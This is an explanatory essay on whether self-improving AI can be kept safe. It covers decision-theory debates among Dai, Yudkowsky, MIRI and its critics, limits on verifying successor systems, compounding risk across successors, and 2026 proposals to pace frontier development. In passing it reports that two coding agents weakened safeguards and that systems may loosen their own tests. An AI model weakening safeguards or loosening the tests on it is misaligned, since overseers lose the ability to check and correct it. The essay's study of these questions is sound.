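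The same reader wondered how we could trust an AI to remove its flaws if we can't verify that it has none. Dai replied that we can't verify this for any AI, because nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and a definition might itself be flawed. He hopes that the right way of doing philosophy has a wide "basin of attraction", meaning that a thinker who starts with roughly the right methods will gradually correct the rest. People don't seem to use a decision theory that leads to the right one, but he finds it plausible that their philosophical methods lead to better methods. An AI could consult human philosophers, learn from them, or follow an algorithm for philosophy if someone managed to write one.

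Yudkowsky rejected this kind of plan in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because we don't know what procedure would give the right answer, not because we lack the computing power to run it. He compared the plan to a program that would supposedly solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computing.

Language models make Dai's plan easier to imagine, because they have learned to discuss philosophy without anyone writing an algorithm for it. But the experiment with Kimi is a reason for caution. If 70 steps of training on games can change a model's philosophical conclusions, its methods may not reliably lead it back to the truth.

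Another reader thought the plan was circular, since we would need a safe AI to solve decision theory and might need decision theory to build a safe AI. Dai said he would prefer the world to wait to build such systems until researchers had studied every aspect of their safety, but he didn't expect it to. If it doesn't, he thinks superintelligent AI will have to do philosophy for us, because philosophical progress would otherwise fall disastrously behind other kinds of progress.

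### Will powerful AIs resemble ideal agents?

MIRI's work on decision theory was part of a larger programme called highly reliable agent designs, which also covered logical uncertainty and trust in successors. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for it:

- It is useful for safety in some way, though perhaps not more than other research. Dai has argued for this.
- People need to be less confused about agency before they can align advanced AI. Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and Demski have all argued for this.
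- A precise theory of rationality would let people build an aligned agent from the ground up. Demski expects that such a theory is possible.
- A precise theory would let people predict roughly what any agent will do, even one they don't understand from the inside. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, is working towards this.

Predicting every agent is much harder than building one that we understand. Wentworth has in mind something like statistical mechanics, which lets physicists make predictions about large systems that they could not in practice derive from quantum mechanics alone.

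Several critics doubt that precise theories of this kind exist or would help. Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Rohin Shah thinks MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to build further layers of theory on. Someone might use a rough theory of rationality to improve a training method, but couldn't rely on it to draw conclusions about the system that the training produces. Daniel Dewey pointed out that Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent based on it, are close to what MIRI wanted but don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Richard Ngo argued that machine learning research also makes people less confused, and might do so better.

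Shah also thought that researchers probably wouldn't finish the theory before someone built the first powerful AI systems, which he expected would not resemble the ideal reasoners that MIRI studied. He expected these systems to be only somewhat more capable than people, and thought that methods from machine learning would be enough to make them safe. They could then help solve the theoretical problems before anyone built much stronger systems, which he thought might require such a theory. He added that if nobody could build powerful AI without the theory, we would lose little by leaving it until later.

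One reply is that older theories of ideal reasoning did influence machine learning. Probability theory and game theory helped people build game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, so a theory of agents that are part of their environment might prove just as useful. Shah agreed that this would refute him, but said it would surprise him if powerful AI arrived soon. Another reply is that capable agents will behave more like ideal ones, because an agent that others can easily exploit is less capable. Shah partly agreed. He expected advanced systems to avoid circular preferences, but this doesn't mean they will have a simple goal or choose by calculating the expected utility of every action.

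Shah's forecast has held up so far. Today's most capable systems are language models that developers trained on huge amounts of data rather than derived from a theory of ideal agents. It is less certain that machine learning methods are enough to make them safe, since two of OpenAI's coding agents have already weakened safeguards. Shah's hope that AI would help with the theory is also reasonable. Demski, who has already had help from an AI model, says parts of his programme are now mathematical problems that require less philosophical skill. But he thinks new theorems about trust will also require new ideas.

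Dai has raised the opposite worry, that research on agents could do harm by making AI more capable sooner. By 2012 he was giving this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. This worry is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the research has no bearing on real systems, though a theory with no use now might still become dangerous later.

### Ways to manage without a theory

As an alternative, a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested assuming that part of the learning algorithm always stays fixed, which might make it easier to show the system will end up with good properties. Demski replied that when developers don't know what algorithm an AI has learned, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement.

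Developers can also test each successor before they use it. One final check can't replace these tests, because *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a program that is safe now, and can modify itself without restriction, will still be safe after its next change. People also have to keep the system from loosening the tests, as Pu and colleagues warn. Even a fixed test may mislead if it measures the wrong thing. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem*, repeatedly improving a system on an imperfect measure can make it worse at the real task without changing its goals.

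Small risks also add up. Suppose each successor has a 2% chance of a dangerous fault and testing catches 90% of these faults. Each successor then has a 0.2% chance of an undetected fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one undetected fault across 50 successors is about 10%.

Another response is to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. One principle would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei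 wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

If the wait were the only delay, a 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. The 50 successors in the example above would take about two years to build with the shorter wait and at least eight with the longer one. The longer wait therefore lowers the risk per year, but it lowers the risk from each successor only if people use the time to find more faults.

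When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, 2026). Anthropic's delay shows that one company can slow down for a few weeks, but not that its competitors will.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the proposal is a step in the right direction but far too small. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement, and he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and believes it is possible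 to build AI safely.

A 90-day wait is long enough to run more tests but probably too short to solve an open problem in decision theory. The slowdown Lifland wants would give theorists a much better chance of finishing their work before anyone needed it, but they would still have to show that their theorems apply to the kind of system people actually build.
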